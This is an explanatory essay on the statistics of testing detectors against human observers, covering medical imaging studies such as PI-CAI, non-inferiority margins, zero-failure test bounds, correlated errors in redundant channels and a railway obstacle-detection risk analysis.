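Many medical studies score whole examinations with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve plots the share of diseased cases that a reader flags against the share of healthy cases flagged, as the threshold for flagging a case varies. The area under it, called AUC or AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one.

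This score doesn't depend on where the reader looked. Suppose there are four scans, with two tumours in scan 1, two in scan 2 and none in scans 3 and 4, and a detector makes five marks.

| Mark | Scan | Confidence | What it covers | Tumours found so far | False marks per scan so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90 | Tumour | 1 of 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 80 | Healthy tissue | 1 of 4 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 2 | 70 | Tumour | 2 of 4 | 0.25 |
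| 4 | 3 | 60 | Healthy tissue | 2 of 4 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1 | 50 | The other tumour | 3 of 4 | 0.50 |

*Invented example.*

If each scan's score is its highest mark, the diseased scans score 90 and 80 and the healthy ones 60 and 0. The AUC is a perfect 1.0, although the detector missed one of the tumours and scan 2's score came from a mark on healthy tissue. A surgeon who took a sample at that mark would miss the cancer.

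The free-response ROC curve (FROC) plots the last two columns against each other. A person or detector can make any number of marks per image, and a mark counts as a hit only if it falls close enough to a real object. The log-average miss rate used for pedestrians is calculated from the same kind of curve, with misses in place of hits.

The number of false marks per scan has no upper limit, so the area under a free-response curve has no natural maximum. A common alternative is the chance that a tumour gets a higher rating than every false mark on a randomly chosen healthy scan. Unmarked tumours and unmarked healthy scans both rank below any mark, and ties count as half. In the example, the score is 5.5 out of 8 comparisons, or 0.69.

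Observers can rate their confidence in each mark, which produces a curve like the detector's. A driver who sounds a horn produces only a single point, given by the share of people noticed and the number of false alarms per hour. A fair test then compares the driver with the detector at the threshold it will use on the train.

### Why "no significant difference" does not show a match

An ordinary significance test assumes that the two sides are equally good and measures how surprising the data would be if they were. Weak data rarely give a significant result, even when the two sides differ. Suppose a driver finds 18 of 20 people and a detector finds 14. The driver found five people the detector missed, and the detector found one the driver missed. McNemar's test, the usual one for paired answers, gives p = 0.22, so the difference is not significant. This does not show that the detector matches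 the driver, because it may still be 20 percentage points worse.

Researchers also make this mistake with larger samples. *Artificial intelligence in prostate MRI* (2026) compares a licensed AI with routine radiologists on 959 patients, 830 of whom had significant cancer. It calls the AUCs comparable, at 0.763 for the radiologists and 0.739 for the AI, because p was 0.28. At the usual cut-off, however, the radiologists found 96.0% of the cancers and the AI found 91.3%. The AI missed about 39 more cancers and raised about 21 fewer false alarms. This difference in how they classified the patients was highly statistically significant.

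A study may also find no difference because it was too small to detect one. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence-assisted image analysis on the diagnostic accuracy*, the plan for a study of fractures on X-rays, reports that 18 readers and 500 images would give an 85% chance of detecting a 10-point difference in accuracy. A study of that size could easily miss a 5-point difference.

### A non-inferiority test, worked through

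In a non-inferiority test, researchers start by assuming that the detector is worse than people by at least some margin, rather than that the two are equal. They fix the margin beforehand and reject the assumption only if the whole confidence interval for the difference excludes a shortfall of that size or larger.

Suppose a person and a detector search for the same 400 objects:

| | Detector finds it | Detector misses it |
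|---|---|---|
| Person finds it | 320 | 30 |
| Person misses it | 26 | 24 |

*Invented example.*

The person found 350 objects (87.5%) and the detector 346 (86.5%). Only the 56 objects that one of them found and the other missed contribute to the difference. With b = 30 found only by the person, c = 26 found only by the detector and n = 400:

d = (c − b)/n = −4/400 = −0.01

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n = √(56 − 0.04)/400 = 0.0187

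The 95% interval is −0.01 ± 1.96 × 0.0187, or −0.047 to +0.027, so the detector may be anywhere from 4.7 points worse than the person to 2.7 points better. It passes if the margin is 5 points but fails if the margin is 3.

The pairing makes a large difference here. If the person and the detector had searched separate sets of 400 objects, with the same sensitivities, the lower bound would be −5.7 points and the detector would fail even the 5-point margin. The result of a paired test also depends on how often the two disagree. If the person had found 6 objects that the detector missed, and the detector 2 that the person missed, the difference would still be −1 point, but the lower bound would be −2.4 points and the detector would pass both margins.

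A tester can help a detector pass by adding easy objects. Adding 600 objects that both the people and the detector find shrinks the difference to −0.4 points and raises the lower bound to −1.9. The detector now passes the 3-point margin, although its results on the original 400 objects haven't changed. Testers therefore also have to fix the mix of easy and hard objects in advance, preferably to match the mix in service.

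The calculation also assumes that the objects are independent. Four hundred video frames of the same worker are closer to one object than to 400. The calculation covers only one observer, so a claim about observers in general must account for variation between them. A detector can pass any test of sensitivity if its threshold is low enough, so the design also needs a separate test for false alarms, with its own margin.

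### Who sets the margin?

The acceptable gap between a detector and human observers depends on how the detector will be used, and cannot be determined by statistics. With a 5-point margin, a detector can pass even if it would miss nearly 5 more of every 100 people on the track than the observers would. That might be acceptable for a detector that also works at night, when drivers see little, but not for one that replaces the only check before a train enters a work site.

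Medical researchers often use a margin of 0.05, but they can choose a different one. *AI-powered prostate cancer detection* (2025) tested a commercial product called Pi on 252 patients and accepted a 10% difference. Pi had an AUC of 0.91 and the radiologists 0.95, so it passed, and the study concludes that Pi "matches the performance" of radiologists. At a threshold fixed beforehand, Pi had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 67%, compared with 99% and 73% for the radiologists. Pi would almost certainly have failed with a 0.05 margin, because the estimated gap was already 0.04 and the sampling error with this many patients is probably larger than the remaining 0.01.

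A margin for the AUC is also hard to relate to harm, because the AUC averages over all thresholds, including ones that nobody would use. A gap of 0.05 in AUC does not correspond to any particular number of missed cancers, whereas a gap in sensitivity at the working threshold does.

Developers gain from a wide margin, while passengers, track workers or patients bear the risk of the extra misses, so there is a good case for having someone independent of the developer set the margin, stated in additional misses, before anyone sees the results. Performance can also decline over several generations of detectors. If each new detector may be 5 points worse than the one it replaces, the fourth could be 20 points worse than the original observers even though every version passed its test. Comparing each version directly with people prevents this.

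### PI-CAI: 62 radiologists and 400 scans

Few comparisons meet as many of these conditions as PI-CAI, published in *The Lancet Oncology* in 2024. An earlier review, *Artificial Intelligence Compared to Radiologists for the Initial Diagnosis of Prostate Cancer* (2021), found mostly small, single-hospital studies with flawed designs.

The task was to detect clinically significant cancer, defined as Gleason grade group 2 or higher on a five-step scale of how aggressive the tissue looks. Developers submitted 293 algorithms. The organisers retrained the best five on more than 9,000 examinations and averaged their outputs. The AI scored each suspicious spot and each examination from 0 to 100 (Sayyid and Klaassen, 2024, *PI-CAI Challenge*).

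The 62 radiologists came from 45 centres in 20 countries and had a median of seven years' experience with prostate MRI. The 400 scans were a random sample of the 1,000 hidden test cases. The organisers divided them into four blocks of 100 so that no radiologist had to read all of them. Cancer was present in 133 of the 400 scans, or about one in three, a far higher rate than the readers would see in population screening.

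The correct diagnoses came from biopsies or removed prostates. Patients with a negative scan also needed at least three years of follow-up to confirm that they had no significant cancer.

Readers first saw the same two kinds of MRI image as the AI, along with data such as the patient's age, prostate volume and blood level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA). They then saw images taken with a contrast agent and could change their answers. The main comparison used only these second readings, so the readers had more image information than the AI. But unlike at work, they could not consult colleagues or look up the patient's history.

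The non-inferiority margin was 0.05 on the AUC. The AI scored 0.91 and the radiologists averaged 0.86, and the lower bound of the 95% interval for the difference was +0.02. That is above −0.05, so the AI was non-inferior, and above 0, so it was also superior. Testing for superiority after non-inferiority is legitimate if researchers plan that order beforehand, and Saha says in *PI-CAI Study Evaluates AI for Detecting Prostate Cancer on MRI* that the team did.

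Radiologists give each scan a score from 1 to 5, and a 3 or higher normally leads to a biopsy. Here is the comparison at that cut-off:

| Reader | Cancers found, of 133 | False alarms, of 267 |
|---|---|---|
| Average radiologist | 119 | 113 |
| AI, same sensitivity | 119 | 56 |
| AI, same specificity | about 128 | 113 |

*Counts derived from PI-CAI's published rates.*

At the same sensitivity, the AI also flagged 20% fewer of the slow-growing cancers that often need no treatment. These are large improvements, but the researchers set both thresholds using the test cases, as in the Danish mammography studies.

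The comparison with routine care was much closer. The organisers took the original radiologists' reports on all 1,000 test cases and set the AI to match the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.1%. At that setting, the AI's specificity was 68.9% and the radiologists' was 69.0%. The lower end of the interval for the difference was −4 points.

This passes a 5-point margin by the ordinary rule, and Sayyid and Klaassen call the AI non-inferior. But according to the study's abstract, non-inferiority "was not confirmed". This may be because the rule Sayyid and Klaassen describe also required a test statistic above zero, and the AI's specificity was very slightly lower. The team described the AI as "comparable to the standard of care" in its announcement, *Primary Outcomes Published in The Lancet Oncology* (2024).

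The AI therefore beat one group of radiologists and roughly tied with another. In Hall (2024), *MRI-Based AI Model Facilitates 50 Percent Reduction in False Positives*, the researchers suggest that radiologists in practice did better because they had the patient's history, could consult colleagues and knew how their own hospital took its scans. The AI's advantage applies to radiologists who work without these aids, so the tie is the relevant result for a hospital that wants to replace its usual process.

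The AI may have done slightly better than the tie suggests. Sayyid and Klaassen note that the original radiologists' readings guided the biopsies, so the reference standard somewhat favours the radiologists, as it did in the Danish studies.

The narrow range of equipment limits the conclusion more seriously. One manufacturer's scanners produced 93.4% of the examinations, and the scans used to train and test the AI came from a small group of Dutch and Norwegian centres. PI-CAI is strong evidence that the AI matched radiologists on its test set, but much weaker evidence that it would do so at hospitals with other equipment and patients.

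### External tests since PI-CAI

In *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Prostate Cancer Detection on MRI towards Population-Based Screening*, Saha, Bosma and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that nobody had confirmed the AI's performance in screening, in clinics with poor image quality or in a multiethnic population. Their protocol describes a larger study with 2,010 external test cases from 20 cities in 12 countries, but contains no results.

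The study will test a successor to the original system, trained on 18,371 examinations from 14 countries. The original took an average of 30.5 minutes per case on a typical cloud computer, and the successor should take 4 to 7 minutes. Good results would support the successor, but they could not show that the original would have performed well at the same hospitals.

The planned comparison also differs, because between 33% and 67% of patients in the three external groups had a negative scan and generally no biopsy, so there is no tissue to show whether the radiologists missed a cancer. Saha and colleagues will instead test whether the AI agrees with the standard-of-care diagnosis as often as a randomly chosen radiologist would, within a margin of 0.05, which lets them include every patient. But where that diagnosis rests on radiologists' consensus, a cancer that only the AI can see counts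 as a disagreement. Passing would therefore show that the AI can stand in for a radiologist, but it would be little evidence that the AI finds cancers radiologists miss.

Tests of other systems suggest that performance can vary considerably between sites. *Automated MRI system for clinically significant prostate cancer detection* (2025) reports an AUC of 0.93 on pooled external tests but 0.83 on one public collection, and 0.92 on 1,978 consecutive examinations in clinical use. Pi's results came from six sites with scanners from two manufacturers, and its AUC was at least 0.83 at each site. A hospital considering either product would need to know what AUC to expect with its own scanners and patients, which it cannot learn from a pooled average.

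*Modern integrative prostate cancer diagnostics* (2025), a review, takes PI-CAI's results as support for using AI to sort scans by urgency or as a second reader, but not for the less cautious step of replacing radiologists. However, PI-CAI tested the AI alone. Its protocol explicitly left out whether the AI helps a radiologist who reads the same scan, which needs a different experiment.

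## How much testing does a claim about rare misses need?

PI-CAI's reader study included 133 patients with cancer. That is enough to measure a miss rate of about 10%, but a detector on a train may have to miss no more than one person in 1,000. In a test with 133 people on the track, a detector that met this limit would probably find everyone. A detector that misses one person in 100 would also find everyone about a quarter of the time, so the test could easily fail to tell them apart.

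### Tests without a miss

Suppose a detector finds each object with probability s, and the trials are independent, so that the result of one doesn't affect the others. The chance of n hits in n trials is then sⁿ. A detector with a sensitivity of 90% would score 29 hits out of 29 only 4.7% of the time. A tester who sees 29 hits out of 29 can therefore claim a sensitivity above 90% with 95% confidence. The general rule is:

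sⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln s ≈ 3/(1 − s)

If the test has one miss, the tester has to add the chance of exactly one miss, so the condition becomes sⁿ + n(1 − s)sⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05.

| Sensitivity to show | Trials needed, no misses | Trials needed, one miss | What the shorter test shows if it has one miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 84.7% |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 98.4% |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 99.84% |

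*All at 95% confidence.*

One miss therefore raises the highest plausible miss rate by more than half. Testers also have to choose the number of trials in advance. If they plan 29 trials but extend the test to 46 after one miss, a detector with a sensitivity of exactly 90% passes 7.2% of the time instead of 5%.

Good detectors can also fail short tests. A detector with a sensitivity of 95% has only a 23% chance of 29 hits in a row. A detector needs a sensitivity of 99.2% to have an 80% chance of passing, far above the 90% that the test can show.

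The bound applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. If 15 of 299 encounters take place in fog and the detector finds everyone, the test supports a detection rate of at least 99% overall but only 82% in fog.

### Why 3,000 video frames are not 3,000 trials

Suppose a train approaches 100 people, one at a time, and its camera takes 30 frames of each. The tester has 3,000 frames, but if the detector misses a person in dark clothing in one frame, it will probably miss them in the next. For an average over groups of m frames, where any two results from the same group have correlation ρ, the equivalent number of independent frames is:

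n_eff = n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 30 frames per person and a correlation of 0.8 between them, 3,000 frames are equivalent to 3,000/24.2, or about 124, independent frames. If the detector misses nothing, 3,000 independent frames would support a sensitivity of at least 99.9%, but 124 support only 97.6%. A faster camera that captured 300 frames per person would increase the total to 30,000 frames, but these would be equivalent to only about 125 independent frames.

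When a test has no misses, the formula is only approximate, and the correlation can't be estimated because every result is the same. Counting each encounter as one trial is safer and gives 97.0% here. The tester then has to define what counts as a hit for the whole encounter, such as a detection while the train can still stop.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, assume that frames are strongly correlated if a car has moved less than a metre between them and nearly independent after 10 metres. They call this assumption ad hoc. The 10-metre figure seems optimistic for a single person on a long straight track, because the person's clothing and background may look much the same for 200 metres.

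A detector's errors on objects in the same picture can also be correlated. *Measuring Reliability of Object Detection Algorithms for Automated Driving Perception Tasks* (Xu, Blanchet and colleagues, 2021) estimated the chance of a collision when a car brakes according to a detector's distance estimates. The paper used 3,768 street photographs and treated the errors for different objects in a photograph as independent, which enlarged the sample about fourfold. But glare can affect every object in a photograph. With four objects per photograph and a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, the effective sample size would only about double.

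### Flaw size and the probability-of-detection curve

In industrial inspection, the chance of finding a flaw depends heavily on its size, so a single sensitivity figure for all sizes is of little use. The traditional solution is to test many flaws of about the same size. If an inspector finds 29 out of 29, the zero-failure bound supports a detection rate of at least 90% at that size, but each size requires its own set of flaws.

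A probability-of-detection curve uses flaws of all sizes together. Testers record a hit or a miss for each flaw and fit a curve, often the logistic model:

POD(a) = 1/(1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁ ln a))

Here a is the size of the flaw, β₀ shifts the curve left or right, and β₁ sets its steepness. The size with a 90% chance of detection, a90, is the value of a at which the expression in brackets equals ln 9, or about 2.2.

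This is only the best estimate, so testers also calculate a lower 95% confidence limit for the curve. The size at which that limit reaches 90% is called a90/95. Suppose an inspector has β₀ = 0 and β₁ = 4, with a in millimetres. Then a90 is 1.7 mm, and if the standard error of the expression in brackets is 0.5, a90/95 is 2.1 mm. With four times as many flaws, the standard error would roughly halve and a90/95 would fall to 1.9 mm.

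Comparing people and detectors by this one number can be misleading. Here is the same inspector next to a detector with a flatter curve (β₀ = 1.39, β₁ = 2):

| Flaw size | Inspector finds | Detector finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 mm | 5.9% | 50.0% |
| 1 mm | 50.0% | 80.0% |
| 1.5 mm | 83.5% | 90.0% |
| 2 mm | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| 3 mm | 98.8% | 97.3% |
| 5 mm | 99.8% | 99.0% |

*Invented example.*

The detector has the better a90, 1.5 mm against 1.7 mm, but it misses about six times as many of the 5 mm flaws. If only flaws above 3 mm can cause a pipe to burst, the inspector is safer. A fair comparison is therefore based on the flaw sizes that matter for safety, with false calls counted separately, since lowering the threshold raises the detection rate at every size.

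When β₁ is positive, the logistic model also assumes that larger flaws are easier to find, with detection rising towards 100%. This is plausible for people but could be wrong for a neural network. A detector that examines photographs in small tiles and has learned from cracks with visible ends may miss a long crack that crosses a whole tile. If the test contains few long cracks, the fitted curve may still show 99% detection for them, because it extrapolates from shorter ones. Testers can check for this by including enough large flaws and comparing the curve with the share actually found in each size range. Misses also depend on more than size, so a curve fitted to wide-open cracks may not hold for tight ones of the same length.

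### Very low failure rates

If train drivers miss a few percent of the people on a track, a few hundred independent encounters could show that a detector misses no more than they do. Requirements for safety-critical equipment can be far stricter. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites limits of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour for civil aircraft and 10⁻¹² failures per hour for a processor in urban trains.

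In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year, Butler and Finelli calculated how long testing to such limits would take. If a system's allowed probability of failure is 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, its average time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. Running 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce the first failure.

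Testing still takes too long even if faults are fixed as they appear, because the common faults appear first and each later one takes longer to find. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the failure rates of six experimental programs as their programmers removed bugs. By their extrapolation, finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

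They found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to the same level of reliability takes only 16 days. Obstacle detection partly fits, since obstacles are rare and recorded film can be played quickly. But testers need film of different obstacles, because replaying the same film adds no information.

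### What can prior evidence add?

Bayesian methods combine test results with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what the assessor believed before the test. In principle, good prior evidence can replace some of the testing.

Littlewood and Strigini used this approach and still reached a pessimistic conclusion. If an assessor starts with no knowledge and sees no failure in t₀ hours, the chance of another t hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, there is a 50% chance of another 1,000, and even odds of lasting another 10⁹ hours require a failure-free test of 10⁹ hours. An assessor who can test for only 1,000 hours but wants even odds of a million more must have nearly that much confidence in the system before testing begins.

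A developer's good record is weak support for such a belief. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded in all n uses, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2), assuming no other knowledge. That is 86% after five successes. They accept that combining several kinds of evidence helps, but not, they argue, by the several orders of magnitude needed.

Later researchers developed conservative Bayesian inference, which asks the assessor for only a few beliefs and uses the least favourable prior that fits them. Suppose an assessor is 70% sure that a detector misses at most one person in 10,000, and wants to be 95% sure that it misses at most one in 1,000. The least favourable prior puts a 70% probability on a miss rate of exactly one in 10,000 and 30% on a rate just above one in 1,000. The assessor then needs 2,329 trials without a miss, compared with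 2,995 if no prior is used. An assessor who starts 90% sure needs only 830, but one who starts 50% sure needs 3,270, which is more than without a prior.

Prior evidence saves many tests only when it is already strong. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) gives examples in which a limit of one failure in 10,000 demands requires between 46,861 and 51,882 demands without failure, slightly more than the 46,050 that the ordinary zero-failure bound needs at 99% confidence. It is hard to see where strong prior evidence would come from for a neural network, since a high average precision on a benchmark is compatible with many different rates of rare misses.

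The Bayesian analysis can also allow for correlated tests. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even slight correlation can, in the worst case, lead to "dangerously optimistic" claims. When tests may be correlated and prior evidence is weak, more testing can be futile. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains that the most cautious assessor may then become less confident as successes accumulate, because a long run of successes also fits a system that is slightly worse than required and tends to repeat its last result.

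Assessors also need a rule for how to count tests after a system fails and is fixed. According to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Littlewood and Wright showed in 1997 that it is more cautious to keep the failure and the earlier successes in the count, and assume that the fix changed nothing, than to restart from zero. Even that assumption may be too optimistic for a neural network. Retraining can change every weight, so the new version may miss people the old one found.

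### Redundant channels

If a whole system can't be tested to the required level, an alternative is to combine several channels, each a sensor with its own detection software, and test each channel to a lower level. If two channels each miss 1% of obstacles and their misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle 0.01% of the time. Showing 99% sensitivity takes a few hundred trials per channel, whereas showing 99.99% for the whole system takes about 30,000.

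Gottschalk and colleagues calculated how much testing two independent channels would save for an automated car that should cause far fewer deaths than human drivers. On their most favourable assumptions, direct testing requires 1.5 trillion labelled frames, at a cost of about €1.16 trillion. With the two channels, 52 million frames would be enough.

However, this depends almost entirely on independence. If each channel has a miss rate p and their misses have correlation ρ, both miss an obstacle with probability:

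p_both = p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 1% and ρ = 0.5, the joint miss rate is 0.505%, about 50 times the 0.01% expected if the channels were independent. The second channel only about halves the miss rate. Even a correlation of 0.01 roughly doubles the joint miss rate, from 0.01% to 0.02%.

Channels can have correlated misses without sharing any code or training data. Suppose 2% of obstacles are so hard to see that each channel has a 50% chance of missing them, independently of the other channel, and neither ever misses the rest. Each channel then misses 1% of all obstacles, and both miss the same 0.5%, which gives a correlation of 0.49. The misses are correlated because both channels have trouble with the same obstacles. Littlewood and Strigini give this as one reason why separately written programs fail together.

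Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who had 27 versions of a program written separately and ran them on a million inputs. The average version failed on 0.07% of inputs, and versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Gottschalk and colleagues found the same with neural networks that classify small pictures. The correlation between two networks' errors ranged from 0.57 to 0.74. Changing a network's design or starting weights made almost no difference, but training the two networks on separate pictures reduced the correlation from 0.71 to 0.58 for handwritten letters. A training penalty could reduce the correlation below 0.3, but average accuracy then fell from over 91% to about 72%. In a separate experiment, five networks each classified a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, and the average correlation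 was about 0.24.

These were small classifiers on simple pictures, so the exact values may not apply to detectors on trains. The results with different angles suggest that channels with different sensors would be less correlated than two networks behind one camera. But different sensors can also fail together. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) may both miss a stationary object because their software has difficulty separating it from the background. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that software faults can also freeze or delay the data before the system combines the channels.

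Testing for independence doesn't avoid the need for data either. To treat two channels as independent, the correlation between their misses has to be about as small as the miss rate of a single channel. Gottschalk and colleagues show that confirming such a low correlation takes about as many trials as testing the whole system directly.

### The Bremen analysis of a driverless freight train

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) apply redundancy to obstacle detection on freight trains that run at up to 120 km/h with nobody on board. They limit the hazard rate, the rate at which the system reports a clear track when an obstacle is present, to 10⁻⁷ per hour. They conclude that a system with cameras alone could already meet this limit.

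They first list the ways in which the system could miss an obstacle, such as a broken sensor or a faulty network. Then they estimate each channel's residual error, the chance that it misses an obstacle because of what it has or hasn't learned. For the neural network, they divide all the images it labels "obstacle" into classes. Two images belong to the same class if one can be gradually changed into the other without the network's answer changing on the way. Testers then draw random obstacle pictures until they have seen every class at least once. If class i makes up a share p_i of the pictures, this takes on average:

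E(X) = ∫₀^∞ [1 − Π(1 − e^(−p_i x))] dx

Mathematicians call this the coupon collector's problem, after people who collect a full set of coupons from random packets. The testers then suppose there is one more class of obstacles, with share p_u, that the network always misses. They calculate how many further draws would very probably reveal it. If those draws turn up no such obstacle, they conclude that the class does not exist.

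In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) argue that using the network's internal structure in this way is essential to show that the tests have covered the whole network. The classes show which of the network's known responses the test has exercised, but they don't reduce the number of pictures needed to rule out an unknown class. The chance that n independently drawn pictures all miss such a class is (1 − p_u)ⁿ, so ruling out one that makes up one obstacle in a million still takes about three million pictures.

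The next step combines two channels into a module, one using a neural network and the other conventional image processing. A voter reports an obstacle if either channel does. For illustration, Gleirscher and colleagues assume that each channel misses 4% of obstacles. If the misses are independent, the module misses 0.16% of obstacles (0.04²). They also assume two obstacles or episodes of degraded images per day. This gives 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ misses per hour, although the paper's figure is 6 × 10⁻⁵. Both figures are hundreds of times above the limit.

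They therefore add two more modules and brake the train unless all three agree that the track is clear. The system now misses an obstacle only if all six channels do:

hazard rate = (2/24) × 0.0016³ = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

This is about 300 times better than required, but it assumes that misses are independent both within and between the modules. To check this for the two channels in a module, Gleirscher and colleagues propose finding the pixels that were essential to each channel's answer and testing statistically whether the two sets are related. If the test finds no relationship, they treat the misses as independent.

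I don't think this follows. One channel might use a person's outline and the other their movement, and both could still miss someone lying motionless in dark clothes. Failing to find a relationship also doesn't show that none exists, as with the "no significant difference" results in reader studies. The analysis treats fog, snow and sandstorms separately, assuming that at least one channel will detect that its images are useless and stop the train.

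If the misses within each module have a correlation of 0.5, each module misses 2.1% of obstacles instead of 0.16%. The hazard rate is then 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is above the limit even if the three modules are independent. To meet the limit, the correlation within each module would have to stay below about 0.23.

Dependence between modules could be much worse. If just one obstacle in 1,000 is invisible to all six channels, the hazard rate is at least 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, more than 800 times the limit. The system meets its target only if all six channels miss the same obstacle no more than about 1.2 times in a million. Showing this directly, at 95% confidence, would take about 2.5 million independent obstacles without a joint miss. At two obstacles a day, one train would take about 3,400 years to encounter that many.

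The calculation also leaves out false alarms, because the model covers only situations with an obstacle or degraded images. A system that brakes when any of six channels reports something could stop for up to six times as many false alarms as a system with one channel.

In a much smaller experiment, testers could place 1,000 varied obstacles on a track and count how many both channels in a module miss. With each channel missing 4% of obstacles, they would expect one or two joint misses if the misses were independent and about 21 if the correlation were 0.5. Such a test could quickly expose a strong dependence, but a good result would not establish the hazard rate. Butler and Finelli give an example of a system that runs three versions of a program and fails when at least two of them fail together. Each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and joint failures occur once in 10 million hours.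 A 100-year test would probably show no joint failure, and an assessor who then assumed independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

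## Where do detectors fail when people do not?

A detector that misses no more people than drivers do can still miss someone almost any driver would notice. For example, frost on a camera's window might hide a worker from the network, while a driver looking through similar frost would still see him. Replacing the driver would put that worker in new danger, even if the detector finds someone else the driver would have overlooked. Testers therefore need to know which objects people and detectors miss, as well as how many.

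### Image changes that people tolerate

Hu and colleagues address this problem with the requirement mentioned at the start, that a change to an image should not affect the machine's decisions if it does not affect people's. They turn this into two rules. Correctness-preservation requires the machine to be at least as accurate on the changed images as on the originals. Prediction-preservation requires it to keep giving the same answers, right or wrong. Testers could check the second rule on unlabeled footage, but a classifier that answered "no car" to every picture would pass.

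To set a limit on each change, the researchers needed a common scale. The settings of an image-editing program don't provide one, because brightening a dark picture can reveal a car and brightening a pale one can wash it out. Hu and colleagues instead define the visual change Δ_v between an original and its altered version:

Δ_v = 0 if people cannot see the change or it improves the picture

Δ_v = 1 − VIF otherwise

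Visual information fidelity (VIF) is an existing estimate of how good an altered picture looks to people, where 1 means as good as the original. In the paper, a brightened picture has a visual change of 0.51, and a badly blurred one has 0.99.

About 2,000 online workers then looked at pictures for 200 milliseconds each and answered whether they showed a car. The eight changes were to colour values, contrast, focus, brightness, frost, colour jitter, JPEG compression and random noise. For each change, the researchers used 1,000 pairs of original and altered pictures. Five people judged each picture, and nobody saw two versions of the same picture. The researchers sorted the pairs by the amount of visual change and looked for the point where people did significantly worse than on the originals.

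With frost, people's accuracy held up to a visual change of 0.84, and their answers stayed the same up to 0.91. Their accuracy held up to 0.98 with blur, but only up to 0.48 with colour jitter. These limits apply only to similar pictures. In CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny, blurry pictures, the frost limit was 0.61. A railway would have to repeat the experiment with images from its own cameras, and probably with longer viewing times, because a driver who can look for several seconds may tolerate more frost than someone who has a fifth of a second.

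None of the 13 classifiers met either requirement with 95% confidence. Accuracy fell much more for some than for others. Within the human limits for frost, the error rate of ResNet-50, a common network, rose from 0.4% to 0.9% on ordinary photographs. The error rate of a network called RLAT rose from 0.5% to 5.9% on the tiny pictures.

All 13 failed, but this is less informative than it sounds because the pass mark was nearly impossible to reach. A network passed only if its estimated drop in accuracy plus 1.645 standard errors was zero or less. For ResNet-50 and random noise, that sum was 0.45 + 1.645 × 0.61, or about 1.5 percentage points. With the same standard error, ResNet-50 would have needed to be one point more accurate on noisy pictures than on clean ones to pass. It was already right on 99.5% of the clean ones, so even a perfect score on the noisy ones would have failed. Allowing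 a small drop in accuracy, fixed in advance as in a non-inferiority test, would solve this.

Hu and colleagues propose using average precision to apply the same rule to detectors, but they leave the experiments to future work. The visual-change measure would also need adapting, because it compares whole images. The distant person on the track covers about 48 of the camera's two million pixels, so a speck of dirt on the lens could hide that person completely and leave the visual change close to zero.

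### Equal miss rates, different misses

Even if frost lowers a detector's accuracy no more than a driver's, the two may go wrong on different pictures. Error consistency measures how far their errors coincide, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce:

EC = (p_obs − p_exp)/(1 − p_exp)

p_exp = p_A p_B + (1 − p_A)(1 − p_B)

p_obs is the share of cases that observers A and B both get right or both get wrong. Their accuracies are p_A and p_B, and p_exp is the share we would expect if their errors were independent.

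Suppose a driver and a detector each find 90 of 100 people, so that p_exp is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82.

| Missed by both | Missed only by the detector | Missed only by the driver | p_obs | EC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0.80 | −0.11 |

*Invented example.*

The miss rates are equal in every row, but if the detector replaces the driver, the number of people who lose the protection they had ranges from none to ten. When miss rates are equal, error consistency equals the correlation between misses that we used for redundant channels.

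In the Danish mammography study by Kühl and colleagues, only the first radiologist found roughly 12% of the cancers, and only the AI found roughly another 11%. This 23% total corresponds to an error consistency of about 0.5.

Such differences arise partly because people don't examine every part of an image equally. *Assessment of Faster R-CNN in Man-Machine collaborative search* (2019) divides human misses into search errors, where the person never looks at the target, and recognition errors, where they look at it but don't report it. In its experiment, the more sensitive observers made fewer search errors. A detector computes scores for the whole image, so it can't skip any part of it, but it can miss a small figure when it shrinks the image.

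*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) compared the errors of people and 31 classifiers in naming which of 16 kinds of object appeared in pictures altered by distortions such as blur, noise or low contrast. The researchers measured the severity of each distortion by how far it lowered people's accuracy, in standard deviations of their scores on unaltered pictures, rather than by its program settings. They sorted the distortions into four groups, from almost harmless to so severe that people could only guess. They left the last group out of the comparison because agreement between guesses means little.

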